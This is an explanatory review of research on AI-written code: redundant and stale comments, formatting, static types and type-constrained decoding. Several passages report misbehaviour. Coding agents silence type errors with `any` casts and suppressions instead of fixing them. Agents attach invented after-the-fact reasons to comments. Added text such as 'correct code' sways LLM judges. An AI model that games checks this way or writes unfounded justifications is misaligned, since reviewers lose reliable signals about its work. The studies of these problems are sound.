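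Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested comments written by language models. They showed 86 Python programmers, two thirds of them professionals, small functions with assertions, which are lines that stop the program if a stated condition is false. Participants had to decide whether each assertion was right for its function. One function returned the elements that two lists had in common, sorted and without duplicates. An exact comment on its assertion mentioned all of these conditions, while a vague one didn't mention duplicates.

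Participants were right 62.7% of the time when there was no comment. Even exact comments didn't significantly improve accuracy, although participants spent about 20 seconds longer on those questions. With vague comments, accuracy was 54.3%, significantly lower than with exact ones. Yet participants rated their confidence higher with vague comments (4.25 out of 5) than with none (3.99). The comments described assertions, not the functions themselves, so the result may not hold for ordinary code. But models can easily write comments that are true but incomplete, and it is hard for reviewers to notice what is missing.

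### How many comments AI writes, and how many are redundant

The amount of commenting depends heavily on the model. *Talking to Itself While Coding* (2026) measured comments as a share of the tokens in each model's code output. The table shows seven of its 14 models, mostly small or older ones, under three kinds of prompt.

| Model | Default | No comments wanted | Comments that say why |
|---|---|---|---|
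| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 0.6% | 0.1% | 50.6% |
| Grok-4.1-Fast | 1.4% | 0.3% | 57.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15.7% | 1.4% | 44.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 22.6% | 0.1% | 49.6% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 37.7% | 26.6% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.4-Nano | 39.4% | 9.4% | 60.4% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 39.5% | 0.1% | 61.3% |

Most of these models omit comments when asked. When asked for comments that give reasons, the models devote about half of their output or more to comments, though few short functions have that many reasons worth recording.

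AI use is associated with more commenting. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) found that AI-generated files in real projects have a higher ratio of comments than human-written ones. In the *Echoes of AI* (2025) experiment, 79% of developers with an AI assistant added comments to their solution, compared with 54% of those without one.

It is less clear what share of these comments is redundant, because Ye and colleagues counted pieces of code with redundant comments, not the comments themselves. They also print an exchange in which a model put "Check if the number is greater than 0" above the line `if x > 0`. When the user asked for something more readable without unnecessary comments, the model replaced that comment with a better one, explaining that zero needs separate treatment because it has no sign.

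Agents that edit existing code can also clutter it with comments that describe what changed instead of why. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) compares agents' changes with reference solutions and lists such comments among the faults. A comment like "Timeout raised from 10 to 30" helps the person reviewing that change, but it refers to a version that someone reading the code a year later has never seen, so it fits better in the commit message.

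### False and stale comments

No published study seems to have counted how many comments in current agents' code are false. The closest evidence is from *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026), which found that agents' pull request descriptions were generally close in meaning to the code changes. This suggests that gross errors are uncommon, but a similarity score would barely change if a description said "30 minutes" where the code waits 30 seconds.

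A comment can also become false when someone changes the code. According to *Documentation Drift in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026), 63.2% of agents' pull requests change code without changing any documentation file. The share was 55.2% for new features and 77.5% for refactoring. These figures overstate the problem, because many changes don't make any documentation wrong. Refactoring in particular isn't supposed to change what the code does. The study also looked at whole documentation files, so it doesn't show how often agents leave an outdated comment next to a line they edited.

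Outdated comments may contribute to bugs. Radmanesh and Imani (2024), in *Investigating the Impact of Code Comment Inconsistency on Bug Introducing*, used GPT-3.5 to find changes that left comments and code in conflict. These changes were around 1.5 times as likely as consistent ones to lead to a commit that introduced a bug, and the risk was highest immediately afterwards. Haste could explain part of this, since a hurried programmer may both fail to update the comment and make mistakes in the code.

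Agents can be misled by outdated text too. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) studied the files in which teams describe their projects and conventions for agents. When such a file specified `print` but the existing code used a logging tool, Claude Code typically pointed out the conflict and then used `print` anyway. Adding one sentence that gave existing code precedence over documentation made two agents follow the code in nine out of ten choices. The study attributes the original behaviour to the harness presenting the file as an instruction. Agents see comments as part of the code they open, so they may be less likely to follow an outdated one.

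### Reasons written after the code

The most useful comment in the bank example is also the hardest to check. Suppose an agent writes `timeout=30` because that value is common in the code it learned from. When later prompted to document its work, it adds the comment about the bank taking 25 seconds. The explanation is plausible and fits the number, but the agent may have had no information about the bank.

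A reviewer would have to check two separate claims. The first is that the bank takes up to 25 seconds, which the reviewer could check in the bank's documentation or the shop's own records, but not in the code. The second is that the agent chose 30 because of this delay. If the agent had read the bank's documentation before it wrote the line, the session log would show it. If it hadn't, asking it again would only produce another explanation after the fact. People also invent reasons for old decisions, but a colleague may at least remember the meeting or failure that led to the decision.

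An explanation based on finished code also tends to justify whatever the code does, including its mistakes. *On the Impact of Code Comments for Automated Bug-Fixing* (2026) shows this with bug-repair models. Accurate comments could help the models, but comments generated from faulty code described its errors as intended, so they didn't help and could mislead the models.

Teams can make the reasons given in AI-written comments easier to check by requiring a source for each one, such as the user's request, a bug report or a measurement. An agent that has no source to cite should leave the reason out.

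### How comments sway reviewers and judges

Comments can affect how much AI-generated code programmers use, even though they don't change what the code does. In *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?* (Li, Treude and Turel, 2025), 173 programmers attempted a JavaScript problem, then improved their answers with the help of a GPT-4 solution. Those who got a commented solution used more of its code, and experienced programmers were no less affected than others. GPT-4 generated the commented and uncommented solutions separately, so the code itself may have differed slightly. All the solutions were correct, so the experiment doesn't show that comments lead people to accept bad code.

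That risk may depend on what people read first. Kaufman and Murali also had ten programmers think aloud, and in 31 of 50 cases they started with the English description and then looked for confirmation in the code. The students in the eye-tracking study mostly read the code first, which should make a false comment easier to spot.

In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) directly tested how comments on wrong code affect LLM judges. They removed all comments from correct and incorrect solutions to programming-contest problems, then added either the words "correct code" or a few comments that described a different task. The table shows the share of Python programs that each judge classified correctly.

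| Judge | Program | No comments | "Correct code" | Wrong task described |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Correct | 84.7% | 92.2% | 60.5% |
| GPT-4o | Incorrect | 63.1% | 51.0% | 82.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Correct | 79.7% | 88.1% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Incorrect | 63.5% | 51.8% | 76.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Correct | 64.2% | 82.8% | 48.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Incorrect | 80.7% | 65.3% | 85.5% |

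Two words of praise made every judge more willing to accept a program, whether or not it worked. The misleading descriptions made them reject more programs of both kinds. Asking the judges to write test cases before deciding didn't solve the problem.

These models are old, and newer ones may be harder to fool. But Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, found similar weaknesses when they added irrelevant cues to the judge's prompt without changing the code. Distracting text in the prompt lowered a GPT-based judge's accuracy at choosing the better of two generated tests from 77.5% to 62.5%. A simple precaution is to remove comments before asking a model whether code is correct, and to have it check the comments separately.

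### Automatic checks

A lint rule that only requires every function to have a docstring encourages redundant ones, because "Charges the card" would pass for a function called `charge_card`. A linter can also compare the parameters listed in a docstring with the function's actual parameters, which catches docstrings that still list a removed parameter.

Runnable examples go further. In Python, a docstring can include a call and its expected result:

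```python
def shipping_fee(total):
    """Return the shipping fee for an order.

    >>> shipping_fee(60)
    0
    """
    return 0 if total >= 50 else 5
```

The standard tool doctest runs the call and reports an error if the result isn't 0. If an agent raises the limit for free shipping to 70, the example fails and somebody has to update it, but the example still passes if the agent raises the limit only to 55. Examples therefore work best when their values are close to the limits.

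Language models can check claims written in ordinary English. *CCISolver* (2025) looks for comments that contradict a method's return type, signature or logic, and ignores those that are merely unclear. These judgements can be wrong even in simple cases. In one of its examples, a comment describing the result as "a collection of wires" was wrongly accepted, although the method returns a map from keys to sets of wires. Automatic repair can also miss a wrong return type. In an example from *LLMCup* (2025), two tools that update comments kept the phrase "returns the list of their names" after the return type had changed.

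Even a fairly accurate checker can waste a lot of time if false comments are rare. Imagine that 50 out of 1,000 comments are false, and that a checker catches 90% of those but also flags 10% of the accurate ones. It would print 45 justified warnings and 95 false alarms. A team could reduce the false alarms by running the checker only where an agent has changed a function but not its comment. If the timing that Radmanesh and Imani found holds for agents, the best time to check is before the team merges the change.

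## Does uniform formatting make code easier to understand?

A formatter parses code into a tree, discards most of the original spacing and line breaks, and prints the tree by fixed rules, without changing what the code does. If a programmer and an agent write the same statements, a formatter such as Black (for Python) or gofmt (for Go) will make their files nearly identical.

Style conventions cover choices that a formatter doesn't change, such as whether to build a list with a loop or in one line, how to report errors, and how to order functions in a file. *A Systematic Literature Review on the Impact of Formatting Elements* (Oliveira, Santos and colleagues, 2022) makes a similar distinction between "legibility", which concerns how code looks, and "readability", which depends on its structure and meaning. Starting from 4,914 documents, the review found only 15 papers that had tested alternative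 code formatting on people. Of the 27 comparisons in those papers, 10 showed no significant difference.

### Indentation

Miara and colleagues ran the best-known early experiment in 1983. They had 86 programmers read a 101-line Pascal program, indented by zero, two, four or six spaces per level, and answer a quiz about it. Those who read the version with two spaces gave the most correct answers, and those who read the unindented version gave the fewest.

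In 2019, Bauer, Siegmund and colleagues repeated the experiment in Java and added an eye tracker (*Indentation*). Each participant worked out the output of four 17-line programs, one at each level of indentation. The researchers discarded the data from 17 of the 39 participants because of a bug in their own software, which left 22, mostly students.

| Spaces per level | Median time | Correct answers |
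|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95 s | 73% |
| 2 | 98 s | 68% |
| 4 | 93 s | 77% |
| 8 | 85 s | 55% |

None of these differences was statistically significant, and eye movements showed no clear effect either. The sample was too small to rule out a modest benefit. Bauer and colleagues estimated they would have needed 304 people to detect a small effect reliably.

Four years later, *Indentation in Source Code*, by Morzeck, Hanenberg and colleagues, found a very large effect with only 20 people, half of them professionals. They took an average of 48 seconds to give the right output for indented code and 134 seconds for unindented code.

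The difference in the tasks probably explains most of the disagreement. Morzeck and colleagues used programs made of nested ifs that did nothing except print something. Here is a small example of the same kind, without indentation:

```java
if (total > 100) {
if (member) {
print("free");
} else {
print("reduced");
}
} else {
print("full price");
}
```

Suppose `total` is 40. The first condition is false, so the reader has to find the `else` that belongs to it. Two lines look exactly alike, and only matching up the braces shows which is the right one. Indentation removes that work:

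```java
if (total > 100) {
    if (member) {
        print("free");
    } else {
        print("reduced");
    }
} else {
    print("full price");
}
```

Now the reader can go straight down the left edge to the second `else` and ignore everything in between. If this is how indentation helps, it should help more when there is more code to skip. Morzeck and colleagues varied this:

| Type of code | Indented | Not indented |
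|---|---|---|
| Reader has to check every condition | 60 s | 145 s |
| Reader can skip some parts | 43 s | 146 s |
| Outer conditions are all false | 39 s | 144 s |

Readers of indented code saved time when they could skip parts of it, while readers of code without indentation took about as long in all three cases. The benefit of indentation doesn't differ significantly between the last two rows.

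The same team then tested the idea on 27 people with randomly generated programs, each made of seven nested ifs. Without indentation, participants took 2.1 times as long on average and got 17% of answers wrong instead of 3%. They took 1.75 times as long on programs with the least code to skip and 2.45 times as long on those with the most. Every participant was slower without indentation, but only about half individually showed a larger slowdown when there was more code to skip.

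Readers could skip little of the code in Bauer's programs. Most of the work was going through a list of values and keeping a running total, which takes just as long however the code is laid out. Each program also had only two blocks, such as a loop with an `if` inside it. Reading real code involves both skipping code and tracking values, and Morzeck and colleagues expect layout to have a much smaller effect there than in their experiment.

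These results support indenting code, but they give a team little reason to prefer one indentation width over another. In *Impacts of Coding Practices on Readability*, dos Santos and Gerosa (2018) asked 55 students and 7 professionals to choose the more readable of two snippets. Two-space indentation got 29 votes and four-space got 21, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Wrong indentation is worse than an unfamiliar width. In the following code, the receipt appears to depend on the condition:

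```java
if (order.total > 100)
    applyDiscount(order);
    sendReceipt(order);
```

In Java, an `if` without braces controls only the next statement, so a second line indented beneath it runs whether or not the condition is true. Langhout and Aniche tested this pattern with students, and the odds of a wrong answer were 56 times as high as with correct indentation. When a closing brace came before the misleadingly indented line, students' answers were not significantly worse, although 73% of them called that version confusing. A formatter removes both patterns because it sets indentation from the program's actual structure. It can't do this in Python, where the indentation itself determines which lines belong to the `if`.

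Poor indentation can also make bugs harder to find. Morzeck and colleagues describe a 2010 experiment in which Albayrak and Davenport asked 88 first-year students to look for faults in about 100 lines of Java. Students whose version contained indentation errors found 25% fewer of the real faults. Of these experiments, this one is the most like code review, but the publication doesn't describe the faults or include the code.

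### Line length, braces and highlighting

The evidence on most other formatting rules is opinion. In the survey by dos Santos and Gerosa, 44 of 59 votes went to the snippet whose lines stayed within 80 characters, and in another comparison 48 of 58 went to the snippet with one statement per line. The researchers had also expected people to prefer an opening brace at the end of a line, as many Java projects require, but 37 of 53 votes went to the version with the brace on its own line. The survey tested each practice with only one pair of snippets, so the votes may reflect other differences between the two.

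Participants in Morzeck's experiment considered code with braces slightly less demanding than code without them, but braces made no significant difference to their overall times.

A brain-imaging study by Siegmund and colleagues, which Oliveira and colleagues summarise, compared conventionally laid-out code with code that had irregular indentation and line breaks in the middle of expressions. Brain activity didn't differ significantly between the two, but the study had only 11 participants.

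Larger changes to how a file is organised may help readers more. In 1990, Oman and Cook arranged programs like books, with a preface, a table of contents, chapters and comments. In two experiments, with 36 and 44 students, readers of the book format answered significantly more questions correctly than readers of a standard style, in about the same time. A formatter couldn't produce the book format, because someone has to write the preface and comments. The experiments also can't separate the effect of the layout from that of the added text.

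Experiments on syntax highlighting, which shows keywords, names and text in different colours, have had mixed results. *Studying and Recommending Information Highlighting in Stack Overflow Answers* (2024) cites one by Advait Sarkar in which people finished a task significantly faster with highlighting. *On the design of text editors* (2020) cites another that found no evidence that it helped novices understand code better. *GazePrinter* (2026) cites a study of 62 people by Park and colleagues, who tested highlighting that marks where each block begins and ends. It changed where people looked but not how well they understood the code. Editors add highlighting when they display a file, so it doesn't depend on how an agent writes the code.

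### Why teams want everyone to use the same format

A team can benefit from a shared format even if no particular format is easier to read. Reviewers usually see a diff, which lists the lines a change adds or removes. If an agent fixes one line of a 300-line file and also switches the indentation from two spaces to four, the diff lists almost the whole file, and the reviewer has to find the one line that matters. Review tools can hide changes in spacing, but they still show lines that the agent broke in different places. These changes never arise when everyone runs the same formatter with the same settings.

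Formatters sometimes make diffs longer, too. Adding one argument to a function call can push the line over the length limit, and the formatter then spreads the call over five lines. The first time a team formats an old project, nearly every file changes, so it is best to do this in its own commit.

A formatter also settles arguments about layout before review, which leaves reviewers more time for other problems. Exceptions may be easier to notice when all the code follows one pattern. Both benefits are plausible, but people in the layout experiments read finished code on their own, so the results can't show how much a team gains.

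Dos Santos and Gerosa cite earlier research which found that open-source projects are more likely to accept contributions that resemble their existing code, and that developers' contributions grow more similar to it as they gain experience in the project. The resemblance may help a contribution get accepted, but experienced contributors probably also write better code, which could explain the higher acceptance instead.

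### Style corrections to agents' code

In *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025) studied how often agents' code needs corrections of this kind. They collected 567 pull requests that developers had made with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, between February and April 2025. The projects merged 475 of them, 261 without further changes. Two of the researchers read the later commits in the other 214 and classified the changes.

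Of those 214 pull requests, 50 (23.4%) included style corrections, which is about one in ten of all merged pull requests. Bug fixes were twice as common, at 47.7%, and many pull requests needed several kinds of correction. "Style" here includes naming and linter warnings as well as layout. In one example, a reviewer removed unused imports (lines that load other code) and put the rest in the right order.

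The researchers didn't classify the corrections to human pull requests, so the study doesn't show that agents are worse at style than people. Projects merged 58.5% of the accepted human pull requests without changes and 54.9% of the agents', a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Developers made some of the corrections with Claude, which co-authored commits in 41% of the revised pull requests. The models are from early 2025, so current agents may need fewer corrections.

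Watanabe and colleagues recommend writing the project's style rules in the instruction file that Claude Code reads. That makes sense for conventions such as how to report errors. For import order and spacing, having the harness run a formatter after every edit is simpler, because the result doesn't depend on whether the model follows the instruction. Teams can write their own lint rules for some of the conventions a formatter can't handle.

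### What formatting costs a model

Models read line breaks and spaces as tokens, which take up room in the context window and cost money. *The Hidden Cost of Readability* (2025) removed one formatting element at a time to measure how many tokens each uses. The table shows averages across programming languages.

| Reduction in tokens | Claude 3.7 | Gemini 1.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input, without line breaks | 14.6% | 17.5% | 7.5% |
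| Input, without indentation | 7.9% | 8.9% | 9.6% |
| Output, average for one removed element | 0.4% | 3.8% | 1.3% |

The savings depend on how each model divides text into tokens. For GPT-4o, removing spaces saved 10.7%, more than removing line breaks did. The savings also depend on the programming language. Removing line breaks from Java saved 18.7% for Claude and 22.0% for Gemini. Newer models may divide text differently, so these figures are only a rough guide to what a team would save today.

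Removing formatting shortened the code the models were given but hardly shortened their output, presumably because they kept writing in the usual layout even when the input had none.

One proposal is to store code in compact form for models and have the editor show people a formatted view. In a language like Java, a formatter can rebuild the indentation because braces and semicolons mark the structure. Python would have to keep its indentation, which is part of its syntax. A formatter can't restore the blank lines that programmers use to separate the steps of a long function, because nothing else in the code records where they were. Some comments also run to the end of the line, so joining that line to the next would make the code that follows part of the comment.

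Storing code in compact form would also make diffs and error messages less useful. If a whole function is on one line, an ordinary diff marks all of it as changed after any edit, and a line number in an error message no longer helps anyone find the fault. It would be less disruptive to store formatted code and have the harness remove the layout just before the model reads it, but the harness would then have to match the model's edits to the original file, which is harder when the two versions differ.

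### What neat formatting can hide

Reviewers may check code less carefully when it looks familiar. Feitelson explained the errors in the loop experiment this way, and *GazePrinter* cites an eye-tracking experiment by Jbara and colleagues in which programmers tended to skim code with a recurring pattern. Both experiments concern the code's structure, so it is only a conjecture that uniform formatting has the same effect.

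In the 2010 experiment, first-year students found more faults when the code was correctly indented, which gives some reason to doubt that tidy formatting makes reviewers miss faults. But the students knew that the code contained faults and were looking for them, while a reviewer who opens an agent's tidy pull request may expect the code to be fine.

Reviewers can also infer less from neat formatting than they used to. Untidy layout in a colleague's code could be a sign of haste and a reason to look more closely, but a formatter makes careful and careless work look the same. Researchers could test whether this matters by giving two groups of reviewers the same change with an undisclosed fault, formatted neatly for one group and slightly untidily for the other, and comparing how many people in each group find the fault.

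## Do static types help people understand generated code?

A formatter changes how code looks without adding any information to it. A type annotation adds information that a tool can check. This function is in TypeScript, which is JavaScript with types:

```typescript
function addShipping(total: number): number {
    return total + 5;
}

addShipping("20");
```

The first line declares that the function takes a number and returns a number. The last line passes text, so the TypeScript compiler reports an error before anyone runs the program. Without the annotations, the code is valid JavaScript, but the `+` joins the two values as text, and the shop charges 205 for an order that should cost 25.

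Static types help tools reject wrong programs and help people understand code, and a language can provide either benefit without the other. Python ignores type annotations when it runs a program, so in a project with no type checker they only inform the reader. A compiler that infers types can check code that has no annotations for the reader to see.

A compiler can reject more code when its types are stricter. In examples from *LACUNA* (2026), the Scala compiler rejects two shortcuts in model-written code. One returns `null` (no value) where the program needs text, and the other names the colours red and green but omits blue.

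### Two strings or two kinds of ID

The choice of types matters as much as having them. Suppose a web shop has a function that cancels a customer's order:

```typescript
function cancelOrder(user: string, order: string) { /* ... */ }

cancelOrder(orderId, userId);
```

The call passes the two IDs in the wrong order, but the compiler accepts it because both are text. A reviewer who sees only the call has to look up the function to notice the mistake. The team can prevent it by giving each ID its own type:

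```typescript
type UserId = string & { readonly kind: "user" };
type OrderId = string & { readonly kind: "order" };

function cancelOrder(user: UserId, order: OrderId) { /* ... */ }

cancelOrder(orderId, userId);
```

If `orderId` is an `OrderId`, the compiler now rejects the call. The part after each `&` is a label that exists only for the compiler. With the simpler definition `type UserId = string`, the compiler would treat `UserId` as another name for `string` and accept the swapped IDs. The function's first line would look the same in both cases, so a reviewer can't tell from it whether the compiler would catch swapped IDs.

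Even a precise type leaves a lot out. A reader can't tell from `timeout: number` whether the timeout is in seconds or minutes. A team could define a `Seconds` type, though, and some languages, such as SPARK, can limit a number to a narrow range.

### Experiments with programmers

*To Type or Not to Type?* (Bogner, 2022) summarises two controlled experiments on whether types help programmers, which gave partly conflicting results. In one, Hanenberg had 49 students write a parser, a program that turns text into a structure a computer can work with. Hanenberg invented a language for the experiment, and each student used either a version with static types or one without. Types didn't significantly improve the students' speed or the quality of their parsers, and students with static types took significantly longer to correct type errors.

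Kleinschmager and colleagues had 36 people work in both Java, which has static types, and Groovy, which they used without them. This time types usually helped:

| Kind of task | Number of tasks | Tasks on which static types helped |
|---|---|---|
| Using existing code | 5 | 4 |
| Fixing type errors | 2 | 2 |
| Fixing errors in the program's logic | 2 | 0 |

The experiments had different results for type errors. The second design is better at detecting an effect because it compares each person with themselves, which removes much of the variation between programmers. Hanenberg's students also had to learn an unfamiliar language.

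A reviewer of an agent's change has to work out what the existing code expects, and Kleinschmager's results suggest that static types help with this. The reviewer also has to notice faulty logic, but types made no difference to that in the study. None of the participants read AI-written code, so we can only assume that the results apply to it.

*Automating Just-In-Time Python Type Annotation Updating* (2026) cites an experiment that separated the effect of type names from that of type checking. According to the title of the experiment's paper, type names made a library's functions easier to use even without a type checker, as long as the names were correct.

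That condition matters when a model writes the annotations. *Prompt Less, Infer More* (Oh, Pradel and Oh, 2026) tested tools that add missing types to 12 real Python projects. Aider, a general-purpose coding assistant, reached an accuracy of up to 84%, compared with 69% for the best earlier specialised tool. Even at 84%, about one annotation in six is wrong or missing. Aider also cost about $58 on a project of 14,000 lines, partly because it called the model for every function, however trivial. The paper's own tool first works out the easy types by ordinary program analysis, which cut the cost by about three quarters and slightly improved accuracy.

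A type checker catches wrong annotations only where they conflict with other code. In a project that doesn't run one, a wrong annotation misleads readers as a false comment would.

### TypeScript and JavaScript projects

Bogner also compared 305 TypeScript applications on GitHub with 299 JavaScript ones, using a static analyser and the projects' own records. The analyser flags "code smells", which are patterns defined in the tool as signs of poor maintainability.

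| Average per project | JavaScript | TypeScript |
|---|---|---|
| Code smells per 1,000 lines | 25.5 | 13.4 |
| Cognitive complexity per 1,000 lines | 322 | 90 |
| Share of commits that fix bugs | 12.6% | 20.6% |
| Days to resolve a bug | 31.9 | 33.0 |

The TypeScript projects look much better on the first two measures. The gap in cognitive complexity is partly due to a minority of extreme JavaScript projects, since the medians are 157 and 77. Bogner takes the lower score to mean that the code is easier to understand, but the study didn't test this with people.

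The result for bug fixes is the opposite of what Bogner expected, but it doesn't show that types cause bugs, because different teams wrote the two sets of applications. The TypeScript projects had almost three times as many recorded issues, so their teams may have reported and labelled bugs more thoroughly. The study counted a commit as a bug fix if its message contained the words "bug" and "fix", so the count also depends on how a team writes its commit messages.

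Gao and colleagues, whose work Bogner summarises, avoided this problem by examining 400 known bugs in JavaScript projects. They found that TypeScript would have prevented 60 of them (15%). This figure leaves out mistakes that a type checker would have caught while the programmer was still typing, because all 400 bugs had already got into the projects' code.

### Type-constrained decoding

An agent normally writes some code, runs the type checker, then reads the errors and tries again. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He et al., 2025) presents a method that checks types while the model is writing and blocks any token that would make a type error inevitable.

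In one of their examples, a model is writing a function that tests whether some text contains a whole number. It has already converted the text to a number called `num` and has written `parseInt(num`. The built-in function `parseInt` requires text, so the program will not compile if `num` goes in as it is. The method then works like this:

1. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities.
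2. A checker adds the token to the unfinished program and works out whether any continuation could still give a program with correct types.
3. If none could, the software sets the token's probability to zero and draws another, without running the model again.
4. If one could, the token stays, and the model moves on to the next.

An ordinary compiler can't do step 2, because it checks only finished programs. Mündler and colleagues' checker tracks which names exist and what type each has, then searches for operations that turn the current type into the type needed. `.toString()` turns a number into text, so the checker allows it. It rejects `, 10)`, which would complete the call with `num` still a number. Without the checker, CodeLlama 34B wrote `, 10)`, but with it, the model wrote `.toString()` and completed the program correctly.

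Mündler and colleagues tested six open-weight models with 2 to 34 billion parameters on TypeScript versions of HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming problems. The number of programs that failed to compile fell by 75% on HumanEval and 56% on MBPP. Eliminating every syntax error would have reduced that number by only 9% and 5%.

The effect on correctness was much smaller. When the models wrote new functions, the share that passed all tests rose by 3.5% in relative terms. For example, Qwen2.5 32B rose from 79.6% to 81.8% on HumanEval. The relative gain was 37% when the models repaired code that hadn't compiled. Generation took 39% longer on HumanEval and 52% longer on MBPP.

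In *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (June 2026), Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues ran a larger test and reached the opposite conclusion about correctness. They used the same checker and the same six models, which wrote more working programs without the checker in nearly every setting. At the lowest level of randomness, Qwen2.5 32B solved 72.3% of HumanEval problems with the checker and 82.3% without it.

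The checker covers only part of TypeScript, so it also rejects valid code. Gemma 2 2B wrote 4,231 programs that compiled, and the checker would have blocked 982 of them. One called a function named `isPalindrome` before defining it, which TypeScript allows but the checker doesn't. Under the constraint, the model wrote `is` and then had to complete the name of an existing function, so it wrote `isNaN`, which tests whether a value is not a number. The resulting program had correct types but was wrong. In other cases the model repeated itself until it ran out of time.

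The two studies can both be right, because they used the checker differently. Mündler and colleagues applied it only when an unconstrained program had failed to compile, to imitate a checker that supports the whole language. A program that doesn't compile can't pass its tests, so applying the checker couldn't make the results worse. Biagiola and colleagues applied it to every program, including those that would have worked without it. They also found that training the models to write code the checker accepts narrowed the gap.

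The method is also hard to use with the strongest models, because it needs the full list of token probabilities, which commercial providers generally don't offer. Even where it can be used, it does little for readers, because code with correct types can still be baffling, such as a function that calls `isNaN` to look for palindromes.

### What the 94% figure counts

Advocates of typed languages for AI often cite a figure of 94%. In GitHub's *Why AI is pushing developers toward typed languages*, Cassidy Williams writes that type-check failures made up 94% of compilation errors in a 2025 study, then asks readers to imagine that "94% of your failures went away". The passage is partly a joke, as it also promises clearer skin, but it treats a share of compilation errors as a share of all failures.

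Mündler and colleagues found that, averaged over their tests, 94% of compilation errors were failed type checks and the other 6% were syntax errors. These percentages don't cover programs that compile but do the wrong thing, which are much more common than programs that don't compile. When Biagiola and colleagues ran Qwen2.5 32B on HumanEval without constraints, 17.7% of its programs failed, but only 1.9% failed to compile. Even if every one of those compilation failures was a type error, preventing them all would have removed only about 11% of the failures.

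The 94% also depends on a broad definition of a type error, which includes using a name that doesn't exist, leaving out a required input and forgetting to return a value. *Unreliable in Practice?* (Nogueira, Vieira and Campos, 2026) used narrower categories for 86,726 programs that had failed to compile or crashed. Seven models wrote the programs in four statically typed languages. The table shows the main causes of compilation errors.

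| Cause | C++ | C | Java | Rust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mismatched types | 20.3% | 21.9% | 43.0% | 43.4% |
| Missing import | 56.6% | 35.5% | 8.1% | 20.5% |
| Undeclared variable | 6.1% | 10.4% | 15.7% | 3.8% |
| Undeclared function | 6.8% | 16.8% | 1.8% | 1.4% |
| Broken memory-ownership rule | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 16.7% |

These results are consistent with the 94% figure, because a TypeScript compiler would report most of these causes during type checking. But passing the wrong kind of value, which is what most people would call a type error, accounts for less than half of compilation errors in each of the four languages.

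In 34,057 of the 86,726 cases, the program compiled and then crashed, for example by reading past the end of a list. The study left out programs that ran normally but gave a wrong answer.

Most of the models were small or old, and compilation errors were much rarer in the newest one. On C++ problems, Qwen2.5 14B made 2,486 compilation errors, while gpt-oss-120b made 102. When given error messages, the models produced a working program for only 7.8% of type mismatches, compared with 12% to 15% for simpler faults such as missing imports. Nogueira and colleagues attribute the difference to the fact that adding an import is a local change, while correcting a type requires the model to understand how other code uses the value.

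### Ways around the type checker

An agent that has to make a type error disappear doesn't have to fix it. TypeScript has several escape hatches, and the swapped IDs compile with either of these:

```typescript
cancelOrder(orderId as any, userId as any);

// @ts-expect-error
cancelOrder(orderId, userId);
```

The type `any` turns off type checking for a value, and usually for whatever the program computes from it. The comment in the second version suppresses the errors on the next line. A cast such as `text as UserId` is less drastic, but it makes the compiler treat the text as a user's ID without checking that it is one. A wrong cast therefore gives the reader false information about the value, whereas `any` gives none.

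All three have proper uses. IDs reach a program as plain text, so some code has to convert them to a `UserId`, ideally a single function that first checks whether the text is valid. *Let Functions Speak* (2026) examined code from the 100 most popular TypeScript projects on GitHub. All the inspected definitions of types that work with any kind of function used `any`. A total ban on `any` would make such code hard to write.

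The TypeScript applications in Bogner's study used the `any` type, which turns off type checking, about once per 100 lines on average. Applications that used it more tended to have more code smells, higher cognitive complexity and slower bug fixes, but the correlations were weak (0.17 to 0.26).

Researchers who compared agents' and people's changes to TypeScript projects found that agents were nine times as prone to use `any` and more often used other constructs that bypass type checks. Yet agents' pull requests were accepted at 1.8 times the rate of people's. Reviewers evidently don't treat `any` as a reason to refuse a change, or don't notice it. Passing the type checker is therefore weaker evidence about an agent's code than about a person's, unless someone also counts the uses of `any` and similar constructs.

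*AGENTICTYPER* (Pohle, 2026) shows that code can pass a type check with many errors suppressed rather than fixed. Agents running Claude Sonnet 4.5 added type checking to two old JavaScript projects with 81,000 lines in total. They cleared all 633 initial type errors in 20 minutes for $25, a job that had previously taken an experienced developer a full day, but they left 409 suppressions in the code. Pohle judged 383 of these necessary, because the agents weren't allowed to change what the programs did, and 26 avoidable. In some of the avoidable cases, the agent suppressed errors in several places that used the same faulty code, when one suppression at the source would have been enough.

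Pohle's agents made suppressions easier to review. They marked a suppression for human review if it hid a real bug, and added an explanation if the code was valid but could not be typed without changing it.

Type errors can often be fixed safely without an escape hatch. *Opera* (2026) describes an agent working on Proton Mail's web code that had to make a function accept any text. The compiler reported two type errors. The agent fixed one, then began searching other files while the second was still on the screen. The second error was that a string didn't fit a narrower type that allowed only certain mailbox labels. Another model, acting as a critic, told the agent to declare the list of labels as ordinary strings. That change resolved the error without `any`, a cast or a suppression.

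### Is AI driving the move to TypeScript?

In August 2025, TypeScript became the language with the most contributors on GitHub, about 42,000 ahead of Python. GitHub's *Octoverse* (2025) attributes this partly to AI, saying that typed languages make agents' code more reliable. GitHub, which sells the AI coding tool Copilot, describes its evidence as a correlation.

Its figures for other languages don't fit the explanation well:

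| Language | Static types | Growth in contributors, August 2024 to August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| TypeScript | Yes | 67% |
| Python | Optional | 49% |
| JavaScript | No | 25% |
| C# | Yes | 22% |
| Java | Yes | 21% |

If developers were choosing languages because of their type checkers, Java and C# should have grown faster than JavaScript and Python. Much of Python's growth probably comes from people using it to build AI systems. TypeScript also ranks only third by new projects, with 5.4 million in the year to August 2025, against 9.3 million each for JavaScript and Python.

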